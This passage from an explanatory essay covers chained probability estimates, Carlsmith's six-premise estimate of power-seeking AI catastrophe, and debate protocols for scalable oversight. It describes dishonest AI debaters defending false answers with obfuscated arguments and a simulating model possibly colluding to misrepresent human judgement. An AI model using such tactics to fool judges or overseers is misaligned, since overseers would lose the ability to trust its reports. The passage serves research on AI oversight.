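His main objection concerns the conditional probabilities. A candidate who reaches the fifth stage has turned out stronger than most people expected, so his chance of passing it should be higher than it looked at the start. Suppose a candidate has a 10% chance of being strong, and that he passes each stage with probability 0.9 if he is strong and 0.4 if he is weak. His chance of passing the first stage is 0.45. Using 0.45 for all six stages gives him a 0.8% chance of the nomination, but the correct figure is 5.7%, about seven times as high. If he passes the first four stages, he is probably strong, and his chance of passing the fifth is 0.77.

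*Multiple stage fallacy*, a reworked version of the same argument, grants that Silver knew he needed conditional probabilities. These are hard to estimate because people who only imagine a surprise don't change their minds as much as they would if it happened. The paper also points out that Silver's last stage, a fight at the party convention, never took place because Trump already had enough delegates. An outcome can often be reached in several ways, and a single chain of stages leaves out all but one of them.

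Yudkowsky adds that people avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. If ten steps each have a true probability of 0.97 and a cautious person gives each 0.90, the product is 35% when it should be 74%. A sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps, even if each step looks fair.

Yudkowsky's worst example is Jeff Kaufman's estimate, in about thirty steps, of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that doctors could one day revive a person frozen at death. One reader of Yudkowsky's post noted that Kaufman gave only about a 3% chance of getting frozen and staying frozen without mishap. If that did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make nearly all the later dangers smaller. Nobody could make that kind of adjustment for thirty steps. Kaufman replied that he had since made a new model without the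 steps he thought almost certain to succeed. He had also removed most of the probability he had set aside for "other" failures, because discussion had made him more confident that his list was complete. The fault-tree experiment is a reason to be wary of that second change.

Other readers defended the method. The formula is a theorem, so any mistake must be in the numbers. Some disliked the word "fallacy" because a critic can use it to dismiss any estimate made in stages without finding an error. One saw no particular evidence that the bias was common and worried more about overconfidence. Another passed on a comment from someone who had made predictions in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, and remembered the top forecasters using such chains all the time. That is only a recollection, but Yudkowsky's evidence is also thin because, as with the drug trial, one nomination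 can't show that a forecast of 2% was wrong.

### Six premises about AI

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used a chain of this kind for a much longer-range forecast. He estimated the probability that by 2070 AI systems pursuing power against their makers' intentions will cause an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. He split the claim into six premises, each conditional on those before it, and multiplied their probabilities.

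Open Philanthropy, the funder where Carlsmith worked, asked other people to assess the argument, and he collected their responses in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). The company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, to judge the premises. The table gives their median estimates from May 2023 beside Carlsmith's original numbers.

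| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
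| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith anticipated most of the objections to long chains of premises. He accepted that a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for that. To see whether the number of premises mattered, he rewrote the argument with three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence, as he admitted, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six and had tried to keep the versions consistent. He also wrote a version that estimated the chance of each premise being false, in case listing steps towards disaster had affected his numbers.

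He also defended the method. An argument with few premises can hide how many things must happen for its conclusion to be true. Some outcomes do have many conditions, and a bias in one way of estimating doesn't show that another way is better.

The result was very unstable, however. Adding ten points to each of the first five premises raises the product from 5% to 12%. When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates for the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10%.

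In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number much too low. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* traces part of the disagreement to how each of them splits the claim. Carlsmith's catastrophe requires six conditions to hold together, while Soares's can come from any one of several. If safety needs five independent things to go right, each with a probability of 90%, the chance of catastrophe is 41%. Someone who wants a higher estimate can add items to that list, just as a sceptic can lower Carlsmith's estimate by adding conditions to his. To choose between the two forms, a judge has to ask whether the failure of each item alone would prevent the catastrophe or cause it.

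The superforecasters' median probabilities for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but the same group gave a 1% probability to all six being true. Yudkowsky would expect a gap in that direction. The gap doesn't prove bias, because the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products. Good Judgment's survey asked the forecasters whether multiplying had given them a different answer from their direct estimate, and any adviser who multiplies a chain of probabilities should have to answer the same question. If the two numbers differ, the adviser needs to find out which step caused the difference or which route to the outcome is missing.

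The split still helped locate the disagreement behind the totals of 5% and 1%. The superforecasters thought the first three premises, which cover how soon AI develops and how hard it is to make safe, more likely than Carlsmith did. They disagreed with him about whether failures would become so damaging and whether people would then contain them. They also gave the last premise 40%, while he gave it 95%. That premise depends largely on what makes the future valuable, so a good forecasting record is little help in judging it.

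### Whether splitting makes forecasts more accurate

Experiments with people give only qualified support for splitting. MacGregor (2001), in *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, reviewed studies in which people estimated unknown quantities. He recommends splitting when people are very unsure of the answer, as they often are with very large numbers. When they already have a fair idea of it, multiplying several poor guesses can give a worse estimate than one decent guess. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and Conquer?*, asked people for a range of possible values with probabilities attached, either directly or by estimating smaller quantities first. Splitting did not improve accuracy or calibration. These studies mostly concern quantities that somebody could look up, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts of events.

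*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested splitting directly on four language models. The models answered 100 yes-or-no questions, each with 38 different prompts. The questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. Compared with a plain request for a probability, a prompt to break the event into parts made the Brier score 0.007 worse. A prompt for a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from several guessed quantities, made it 0.008 worse, and a prompt to break the question up by time made it 0.008 better. All three differences could easily be due to chance.

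A prompt to use Bayesian reasoning clearly worsened the score, by 0.030. The models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25, so a loss of 0.030 would cancel most of the models' advantage over that forecaster. The Bayesian prompt also produced the boldest forecasts, which were on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain prompt. Multiplying likelihood ratios for overlapping evidence would make forecasts too bold in this way, but the experiment did not test that explanation. Prompts that asked how often similar events had happened seemed to improve the score slightly, by 0.011 to 0.014, but the gain was significant only in the simpler of two statistical analyses.

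In a second experiment with six models, Schoenegger and colleagues tried longer prompts, including one written by superforecasters. It had the model state its odds, think of two or three related statements, give new odds assuming each statement was true, and then settle on a final number. This made the score 0.023 worse. The prompt left out how likely the related statements were and what the odds would be if they were false. In the drug case, this would mean having the 0.75 but not the 0.8 or the 0.10. The model couldn't have used the scenario formula and had to combine the odds by judgement, so the result is stronger evidence against this prompt than against scenarios in general.

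All these models answered from memory. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes a test in which the models could search the web. For each of 500 questions, an AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 researched and forecast them, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro read the results and the research on the main question before giving a final probability. The Brier score improved from 0.141 without sub-questions to 0.132 with them.

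When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions at random, the version with sub-questions did better in 94.4% of the draws, which is encouraging but not conclusive. That version also used more research, and most of the extra research took place two days after the research on the main questions. Comparing it with a model that did the same amount of extra reading without sub-questions would show how much of the gain came from splitting.

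The improvement came entirely from calibration. The part of the Brier score that measures the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.026 to 0.008. The part that measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't, where higher is better, also fell slightly, from 0.091 to 0.083. The sub-questions seem to have made the model's probabilities more realistic without helping it tell which events would happen.

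Gemini 3 Pro also had no formula to follow. It read the forecasts for the sub-questions and produced a number, and a funder could not check that last step. To justify such a forecast in layers, the model would have to state how it combined the parts, as the adviser did with 0.8, 0.75 and 0.10. The experiment did not test whether accuracy would still improve under that requirement.

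## Ending the chain in human judgement that varies

Formulas can combine the adviser's smaller estimates, but the estimates at the leaves have to come from judgement. Two careful judges may disagree about a leaf, and the same judge may give different answers on different days.

### What a leaf can be

A quotation is the easiest leaf to check. If the adviser claims that a paper reports 31 relapses among 140 treated patients and 49 among 142 on placebo, the judge can open the paper and look. If the adviser has left out an awkward sentence, the opponent can quote it. But debaters first have to find a suitable quotation. Barnes and Christiano published a sample argument about floating icebergs, whose author noted that the honest side would probably lose one branch because it lacked the right passage from Wikipedia, and would have to go back and rebuild that part.

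The count of 31 relapses is also a measurement, and the judge can't repeat it. The funder's staff can read how the trial defined a relapse, find out whether the doctors who counted relapses knew which patients got the drug, and perhaps ask for the data. Beyond that, they have to trust the people who ran the trial.

A base rate is the share of similar cases that turned out a certain way. Suppose 22 of 40 earlier phase 3 trials for this disease succeeded, but only 4 of the 12 that tested this type of drug. One debater can cite 55% and the other 33%, and the judge will find that both counted correctly. They disagree about which trials are similar enough to count, so the adviser should state that choice of trials as a separate sub-claim.

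An expert's estimate is harder to check. The judge can confirm that a specialist put the chance of a valid biomarker at 80%, and can look at her record if she has made enough forecasts to score, but her reasons may never appear in the tree. Other leaves are the judge's own impressions, such as "this recruitment plan looks realistic" or "this flaw is serious enough to ignore the study". No document can settle these, so the only test is to ask the judge again or ask other people.

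Even an accurate quotation may not support the claim above it. Buhl and colleagues separate these two questions when they diagram a safety case (a structured argument that an AI system is safe to use in a particular setting). Each branch ends in evidence, such as a test result, a proof or a survey of experts, and a separate box gives the reasons why that evidence is good enough. In the drug case, the judge would usually have to assess those reasons by direct impression.

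### Why 96% may not be enough

Barnes and Christiano set out two honest arguments about physics problems as trees. Each had about 30 claims, with less than half of the tree written out. The biggest disagreement about any leaf was about 100% versus 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater at the leaves, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

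Proper scoring explains why the judge has to be so sure. Suppose the honest debater gives a leaf a 99.9% probability of being true and the opponent gives it 96%. Under the logarithmic score, the honest debater finishes 0.04 ahead if the leaf is true and 3.69 behind if it is false. A judge who wants to pick the debater with the better expected score should therefore choose the honest one only when at least 98.9% sure that the leaf is true. A judge who has read the source once and feels 95% sure will side with the opponent.

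These small doubts add up. If a conclusion needs thirty independent leaves to all be true, and each has a probability of 99%, the conclusion has a probability of 0.99³⁰, or 74%. At 96% per leaf, this falls to 29%. To keep the conclusion at 90%, the judge would have to be about 99.65% sure of each leaf.

The result is very different if the conclusion doesn't need every leaf to be true. If it holds as long as no more than three of the thirty are false, and each leaf is 96% likely to be true, the conclusion has a probability of 97%. An adviser who can't make the leaves more certain can still look for an argument that depends less on each one.

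### Random error and shared error

Extra judges help when their mistakes are independent. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 90% of the time. A panel of more accurate judges can be smaller. If each judge is right 96% of the time, the majority vote of three is right 99.5% of the time, and the chance of judging all thirty leaves correctly rises from 29% with one judge per leaf to 87% with three.

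Taking the majority view of nine judges doesn't correct a mistake they all make. Suppose the wording of 20% of the questions misleads everybody, and each judge is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority of nine is now right only about 80% of the time, and a majority of nine thousand would do hardly any better. On a question that misleads most people, adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right. If each judge has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of nine has a 27% chance.

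Much the same happens with numerical estimates. If judges overrate the drug by ten points on average, and their estimates scatter by fifteen points around that average, averaging nine estimates cuts the scatter to five points but doesn't reduce the ten-point error.

The funder's reviewers could share an error because they trained in the same field, or because they all read the adviser's summary first. They may all have seen the published trials but none of the disappointing unpublished ones. If a paper omits how many patients dropped out, having nine readers instead of one won't reduce that uncertainty either.

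Choosing better judges is a fairly easy way to reduce random error. Barnes and Christiano first recruited judges through Positly, a service that finds people for online studies, and got poor judgements that seemed to come partly from inattention or weak reasoning. They then gave candidates a short test and accepted those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics condition kept the debate problems hard for the judges.

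Such a test won't reveal an error shared by everyone who passes it. To look for shared errors, the funder could mix in questions it already knows the answers to, or give half the judges a question with the wording reversed. It could also recruit from several professions and see whether the groups disagree. These checks are worth the effort because a debater in training can learn to steer every argument towards a shared error, while it can't reliably exploit random ones.

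### What the safety case assumes about people

Buhl and colleagues rely on this distinction. They imagine a huge process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge every path. Running it would take too much computation, and debate is supposed to give nearly the same answers with much less. Matching those answers is only useful if they would mostly be true, which depends partly on the human judgements that go into the process.

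They expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones. This seems reasonable for a model that learns from many verdicts. But if a funder holds only one debate about one trial, random errors won't cancel out unless it pays for extra judges.

For systematic errors, they assume that people's judgements are not too far from reality, and that the output of the model simulating those people is not too far from what the people would say. Trial debates could provide evidence for the first assumption. In mathematics, researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, but judges who do well there may do badly on other subjects. Where there are no known answers, researchers can check for familiar biases but may miss unfamiliar ones. It is also unclear how small the error has to be.

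The main worry about the second assumption is that the simulating model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps by colluding with the system in training. Buhl and colleagues would try to show through testing that the model can't do this, but they admit that the argument may not hold for a sufficiently capable model.

They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. Irving, one of the paper's authors, and his co-authors have suggested two ways to improve that input. One is a better process, with the right tools for the judges and the right number and type of people. The other is to let debaters block questions that people are likely to get systematically wrong. In the drug case, a debater might block "Does this drug sound promising?" and insist on questions about particular results.

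Blocking would need careful rules. A debater might block a question because the judges would answer it correctly. Somebody would have to decide whether to allow the block, which would be another human judgement.

Buhl and colleagues also chose an easier subject, AI research, where they think moral and emotional biases matter less than elsewhere. Reviewers deciding on a treatment for a frightening disease don't have that advantage.

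### A debate about what people would say

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a debate protocol for judgements that vary from person to person. They treat human judgement as an oracle, which answers small yes-or-no questions but whose workings the protocol can't inspect. Consulting the oracle is equivalent to asking a person picked at random, so if three in four people would say yes to a question, the oracle returns yes with probability 75%.

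The debate is about a reasoning procedure, which is a plan in ordinary language that calls for many such answers. To review whether caffeine helps students learn, for example, the plan is to search the literature, drop studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and then do the statistics. The funder's procedure might be to list every earlier trial of the drug, drop the flawed ones, judge how relevant each remaining one is, and say whether the chance of success is at least 50%. Because reviewers differ, running this procedure twice could give different conclusions.

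If people never differed, a simple debate would be enough. One debater, the proposer, would write out every step, the opponent would point to one, and the judge would check only that step. But when a quarter of people disagree with the majority, a single dissenting answer doesn't show that the proposer has lied. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore have the proposer predict how people would answer.

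The proposer claims that the procedure outputs yes with probability at least 2/3, and the opponent disputes this. They then go through the procedure one step at a time.

1. The proposer states the probability that a person would say yes to the next question, given the answers recorded so far. For "Does this earlier trial have a clear methodological flaw?" it might state 75%.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole number from the total, so 0.48 and 0.81 give 0.29.
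3. If the result is no greater than the stated probability, they record a yes, and otherwise a no. Here 0.29 is below 0.75, so they record that the trial is flawed and leave it out of the rest of the review.
4. The opponent may stop the debate if the proposer has broken the rules, for instance by stating a wrong probability. Otherwise they move on.
5. If the opponent stops the debate, the judge puts the disputed question to many randomly chosen people. The proposer wins if the share who say yes is close enough to the stated probability, and the opponent wins if it isn't. If the opponent never stops the debate, the last recorded answer is the verdict.

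Some steps, such as adding up patients, don't need a human opinion, and the judge can check those against the plan directly.

The shared random number deals with a problem that Irving and colleagues left open in 2018, which is that a dishonest debater could describe thirty lucky events in a row. The shared number is random as long as at least one debater's number is truly random and neither debater sees the other's before choosing their own, so a dishonest debater can't choose which answers get recorded.

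If the proposer states every probability accurately, the opponent is unlikely to win a challenge, because a large sample of people will almost certainly agree. If one of the probabilities is badly wrong, the opponent stops there and the sample shows the error. A dishonest proposer could still shift every probability by too little for the sample to detect. The debate would then run as if the adviser had consulted a slightly different population of reviewers.

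### How far small shifts can move the conclusion

Whether this shading matters depends on the procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure its sensitivity with a number K. The procedure is K-Lipschitz if replacing the actual population of reviewers with any other changes the probability of a final yes by less than K × δ, where δ is the largest difference between the two populations' chances of saying yes to any question. If K = 2, shifts of up to one percentage point in those chances change the probability of a final yes by less than two points.

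If the procedure asks a hundred people a question and returns one of the answers at random, K is about 1. If a conclusion needs thirty separate leaves, K is about 30, since lowering each leaf from 100% to 99% lowers the conclusion by 26 points.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an extreme case, a procedure that reports whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. If a hundred people are all certain to say no, the number is even. If each instead has a 1% chance of saying yes, the chance of an odd number is 43%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to run such a procedure, because nobody can know people's opinions precisely enough for the result to mean anything.

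The theorem covers any K-Lipschitz procedure that returns yes with probability above 2/3 when the right answer is yes and below 1/3 when it is no. If the right answer is yes, an honest proposer wins a yes from the debate at least 3/5 of the time, whatever the opponent does. If the right answer is no, an honest opponent limits the proposer to a yes at most 2/5 of the time. Both bounds hold even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. For a procedure of T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to K² × T × log T, and the number of human answers in proportion to K².

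A debate that gives the right answer only 60% of the time is still useful, because the funder can repeat it and go by the majority. Repeating it about 65 times raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 95%.

The theorem gives no guarantee for a procedure whose probability of a yes is between 1/3 and 2/3, so the funder has to choose its question carefully. Suppose most reviewers would put the drug's chance of success between 55% and 70%. They would mostly say yes to "Is it at least 50%?" and no to "Is it at least 75%?", and debates could establish both answers. "Is it at least 62%?" might split them evenly, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing.

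### What the human answers cost

The number of human answers doesn't depend on the length of the procedure. A review that poses a million questions costs no more to check than one that poses a hundred, if K is the same. The number may still be enormous. The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, and asks the disputed question 192 × d² × ln(100) times. If K is 1, then d is 150, and the judge needs

192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million answers.

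For the thirty-leaf chain, where K is 30, the figure is about 17.9 billion, more than twice the number of people alive.

The proof keeps the effect of small errors on the final probability below one percentage point, which is stricter than the funder needs. By a rough survey calculation, about 2,200 answers are enough for a test that tolerates a five-point gap between the stated and measured shares. A dishonest proposer could then misstate each probability by up to about 7.5 points without much risk. With K at 1, that would raise a final probability of 33% to at most 41%, still below 50%. The thirty-leaf chain would need a tolerance thirty times smaller and 900 times as many answers, or about two million.

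Most of this effort is needed because people disagree. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little a judge has to read when people's answers never vary and both debaters can compute anything. For a calculation with s simple steps, log₂(s) + 3 bits (0s or 1s) are enough. For about a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 to identify the step the opponent disputes and 3 to check it.

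In the 2024 protocol, people answer questions only while the model is in training. After training, the model still runs the debate, but users trust the proposer's result unless the opponent objects. Training also needs debaters that can predict human answers very accurately. When K is 1, an honest proposer has to state each probability to within about a tenth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate what AI systems can do, and they ask whether a looser requirement would be enough.

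The mathematics is probably sound. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* describes a version of the proof in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step. This version takes its random numbers from an outside source and uses different constants. But a computer can't check whether a real review of drug trials has a small K, or whether a model can predict reviewers that closely.

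### What careful people would conclude

Even a perfect debate of this kind only shows the funder what result a procedure built on human answers would give. Suppose nine reviewers in ten wrongly believe that the biomarker is valid. An honest proposer must then state 90%. An opponent who stopped the debate because the biomarker is useless would lose despite being right about the biology.

The stated probabilities also mean something different from the adviser's 62%. Suppose every reviewer gives the trial a 62% chance. They will all say yes if asked whether it is more likely to succeed than to fail, so the honest probability to state is 100%. A figure of 70% might mean that seven people in ten are certain, or that everybody is unsure and some lean the other way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an open problem and would like a way to separate uncertainty about chance events from the judge's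 ignorance of facts.

They also ask what happens when the oracle is wrong about some questions. The Lipschitz condition limits the damage from small shifts in many answers, but a wrong answer can be a large shift in one. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use a condition suited to that case. They call a procedure robust if its conclusion stays the same no matter how someone changes a small fraction of the human answers.

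If a procedure is robust, an AI system can prove its result to the judge without an opponent, because the judge can spot-check the answers. Suppose the conclusion holds as long as no more than 5% of the answers are wrong. If more than 5% are wrong, sixty random checks have at least a 95% chance of finding an error. The full protocol needs further steps, partly to check that the system has correctly worked out which questions to ask. Chen and colleagues see this as an advantage over debate, which relies on two equally capable models, one of them truthful.

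The thirty-leaf chain isn't robust, because one false leaf invalidates it. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no method with a single AI system can efficiently check every procedure that consults an oracle. If the conclusion depends on every answer, the judge has to check them all, unless an opponent who knows where the error is points it out.

Chen and colleagues think it is natural to require robustness, because people make mistakes anyway and a conclusion that a few mistakes can overturn isn't worth much. They suggest achieving it by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people. Rephrasing may reveal errors caused by the wording, and a majority reduces random errors. But if all the reviewers overrate small trials, and 12 of 30 leaves are about small trials, the shared error could affect 40% of the answers, far more than a small fraction.

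### Writing the whole argument out

The 2024 theorem also requires the proposer to write out its whole argument in steps that people could judge, even though the judge checks only one of them. This might be possible for the drug trial if the case is mostly about published studies. It is harder when the adviser's estimate comes from patterns in thousands of earlier trials. Barnes and Christiano remark that experts seem to be justified in 90% confidence far more often than they can write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

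*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the theorem, considers whether some AI reasoning has no such written version. Human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, and under the extended Church–Turing thesis, an assumption about efficient computation, a standard computer can imitate either with only a polynomial slowdown. A version in steps that people can judge should therefore exist, but it may be too long to use. If a model needs 10,000 steps and the slowdown squares that number, the written version has 100 million. According to the post, the written version could be as long as all the text the model learned from.

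The proposer could write out the model's short argument first and expand only the step the opponent disputes. If the short argument has 1,000 steps, and each would expand into 1,000 more, the proposer writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But the opponent has to know which of the first 1,000 steps is false, and sometimes neither debater knows.

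## Debate when neither side can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often defend a false answer with a long argument that contains a fatal error neither debater can locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but has to admit that any particular step is probably fine.

Their simplest example uses prime numbers. A computer can quickly test whether a number with hundreds of digits is prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of a number that is the product of two large primes. Suppose the test shows that such a number isn't prime, and a dishonest debater insists that it is. The debater claims that it has no factor between 2 and some value X, and none between X and its square root. One of these claims must be false, but the opponent has no practical way to tell which. An opponent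 who could reliably tell would be able to find the factor by repeatedly halving the range, and no known method can find it in a reasonable time. As the debaters split the range further, almost every small range the judge looks at will contain no factor, just as the dishonest debater said.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice. The honest debater could explain that people would probably have noticed a mistake in the proof behind the primality test, while failing to find a factor is normal. Their physics puzzles worried them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could use the same kind of argument as in this example on every one of them, and they saw no easy way for a judge to tell these arguments from honest ones.

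The 2018 theorem about perfectly played debates doesn't help here, because a perfect player could factor the number. Amplification has the same weakness. Barnes points out that the human may split a question into sub-questions that the model can't answer, and that nobody can always distinguish such a split from a good one without expanding the whole tree of sub-questions.

### Why uncertain claims make the problem worse

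Suppose the funder's adviser defends its forecast with 1,000 steps, and a rival replies that there is probably a mistake somewhere but can't say where. An honest adviser and a dishonest one would both answer that each step is very likely right. The author of a sound mathematical proof can say that every step is certain, but a forecaster can't honestly say this.

The judge needs a rule for when neither debater can find a flaw in an argument, and the two obvious rules both fail. Requiring the rival to name the false step means that a debater with an obfuscated argument will win. But if the rival can win just by saying that there must be a false step somewhere, it can defeat any long argument, including a correct one.

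Spot-checks work for robust arguments, which are right unless they have many flaws. But if only one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false, checking 50 at random will find it just 5% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is robust, or short enough to search for a single flaw. They believe that many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

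An honest debater could also try to convince the judge that it would have found a flaw if there were one. Barnes expects this to be difficult when the debater's confidence comes from experience. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that an approach will get messy but be unable to give the judge a reason. A specialist in drug trials will often be in the same position.

### Prover-estimator debate, round by round

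*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, answers the question and splits its argument into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each sub-claim is to be true. The prover then has to show that one of those estimates is wrong. If neither system can find the flaw, the prover can't do this, and the estimator wins.

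In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary for other researchers, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare this to reviewing a program written as one enormous function. The reviewer can be fairly sure it contains bugs without being able to point to one, and the author may not know where they are either. Under the new rules, the reviewer's well-founded doubt is enough, even without a specific bug.

These rules are from the July 2026 version of the paper, which corrected an error in the first. Before the debate, everyone agrees on an aggregation rule, the number of layers d, and a limit ρ on how sensitive the prover's argument may be to errors in its sub-claims.

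1. The prover answers the question yes or no. The estimator states the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw turns this probability into a yes or a no. If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover earns 1/ρ^(d+1).
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low (+1), about right (0) or too high (−1).
3. The prover splits the claim into q sub-claims.
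4. The estimator gives a joint distribution over the sub-claims, which is a probability for every possible combination of true and false. Four sub-claims have 16 combinations.
5. A random draw picks one combination from this distribution, and the aggregation rule turns it into a 1 if the current claim would be true and a 0 if it would be false. The prover earns

   stake × (+1, 0 or −1) × (result − the estimator's earlier probability).

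6. The prover picks a sub-claim to continue with. The estimator's overall probability for that sub-claim, added up over all the combinations in which it is true, is now the one in dispute. They go back to step 2.
7. After d rounds of splitting, only a leaf is left. The prover says whether the estimate for it is too low or too high, a human judges the leaf, and the human's verdict takes the place of the result in the formula.

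The estimator loses whatever the prover earns. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. If ρ is 4 and there are five layers, the stakes are 1/1024, 1/256, 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and then 1 at the leaf.

The formula in step 5 rewards the prover for finding inconsistencies. Suppose the estimator gave "the drug works" a probability of 0.9, but its distribution over the sub-claims implies only 0.6. A prover that called 0.9 too high gains 0.3 times the stake on average. Checking this takes no knowledge of drugs, so the debate needs a human only at the leaf. The prover has to say whether the estimate is too high or too low before it sees the new distribution.

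As a further precaution, the prover doesn't see the rest of the debate when it supplies the facts that the human will judge at the leaf. It therefore can't adjust its story to suit the branch under discussion, much as the saved copies of a debater can't in cross-examination.

### Four hospitals and one wrong record

Suppose the question is whether an earlier trial of the drug, run at four hospitals, recorded its relapses accurately. The prover says yes and offers four sub-claims, one for each hospital's records. But the hospitals' figures don't add up to the published total, and both debaters can work out that exactly one hospital's records are wrong, though neither can tell which. Under the older rules, an opponent would have to pick a hospital and would be wrong three times out of four.

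The estimator can instead give a probability of 25% to each of the four combinations in which exactly one hospital's records are inaccurate. Each hospital's records then have a 75% probability of being accurate, but the top claim has a probability of 0% because it needs all four to be accurate.

The prover chooses a hospital and says that 0.75 is too low. Three times out of four, that hospital's records are accurate and the prover gains 1 − 0.75, or 0.25. The rest of the time they are wrong and it loses 0.75. With a stake of 1, its average gain is

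0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.

Calling the estimate too high also gives an average of 0. Splitting the records further doesn't help the prover. If it divides the chosen hospital's records into four batches of patients, the estimator can give each batch a 1/16 chance of containing the error. A prover that calls the resulting estimate of 0.9375 too low gains 0.0625 in fifteen cases out of sixteen and loses 0.9375 in the other, which also averages 0.

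The prover can profit only if it knows something that the estimator doesn't. If it knew that the first hospital's records were accurate, it could gain 0.25 every time by choosing that hospital. An estimator with the same knowledge would have given that hospital a probability of 1 and each of the others 2/3.

### Stability, and why only an honest prover needs it

Suppose that all four hospitals kept accurate records, the totals match, and the prover knows this. A dishonest estimator can still claim that exactly one hospital is wrong. Its estimate for each hospital is then off by only 0.25, but its estimate for the top claim is off by 1, so small lies about the hospitals can support a large lie about the top claim. The honest prover needs an argument that limits how large a lie the small ones can support.

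Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. Consider every joint distribution that an estimator might give for a set of sub-claims, and let ε be the highest probability that a distribution gives to a wrong answer on any single sub-claim. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every such distribution,

P(the aggregation rule gives the wrong answer) ≤ ρ × ε.

In the hospital example, a lie of 0.25 about each sub-claim produces a lie of 1 about the claim above, so ρ is 4. A claim that needs all of its q sub-claims to be true always has a ρ of q. If the claim could still be true when several sub-claims were false, ρ would be lower. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that ρ is the same as fractional block sensitivity, which computer scientists already use to study how much of a proof a checker has to read.

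The growing stakes are designed to match this limit. Suppose the right answer to a question is yes, ρ is 4 and there are five layers. An honest estimator would say 1, but a dishonest one says 0.2, an error of 0.8. This lie reduces the prover's expected opening reward by 0.8/4096. To stay consistent, the estimator must then have an error of at least 0.2 on one of the sub-claims, and the prover picks that one. The error must be at least 0.05 in the next layer and at least 0.8/1024 after five layers. The stake is then 1, so the prover collects at least 0.8/1024, four times what it lost from the lie. If the estimator starts telling the truth halfway down, its new distribution contradicts its old estimate and the prover collects the same amount there.

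The prover has no such protection if its argument is more delicate than the rules allow. Suppose every claim in the tree needs all ten of its sub-claims, so the real ρ is 10, but the rules still use 4. The estimator's error can shrink tenfold per layer while the stakes grow only fourfold. The honest prover loses 0.8/4096 at the start and may recover only 0.8/100,000 at the leaf, so lying is rewarded.

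A dishonest prover gains nothing by using a delicate argument, because the estimator can give probabilities that the prover can't beat. This worked in the hospital example even though a single wrong record was enough to ruin the argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Without stability, some correct answers will go unrewarded, but giving wrong answers still won't benefit the prover on average.

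Brown-Cohen and colleagues' claim about safety needs a qualification. Supporting every leaf with several pieces of evidence and going by the majority can make an argument more stable, but the new argument reaches the right conclusion only if the pieces are independent enough, and the protocol doesn't check this. They acknowledge that somebody has to establish independence another way, and they don't know how to do this in general.

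### The two theorems

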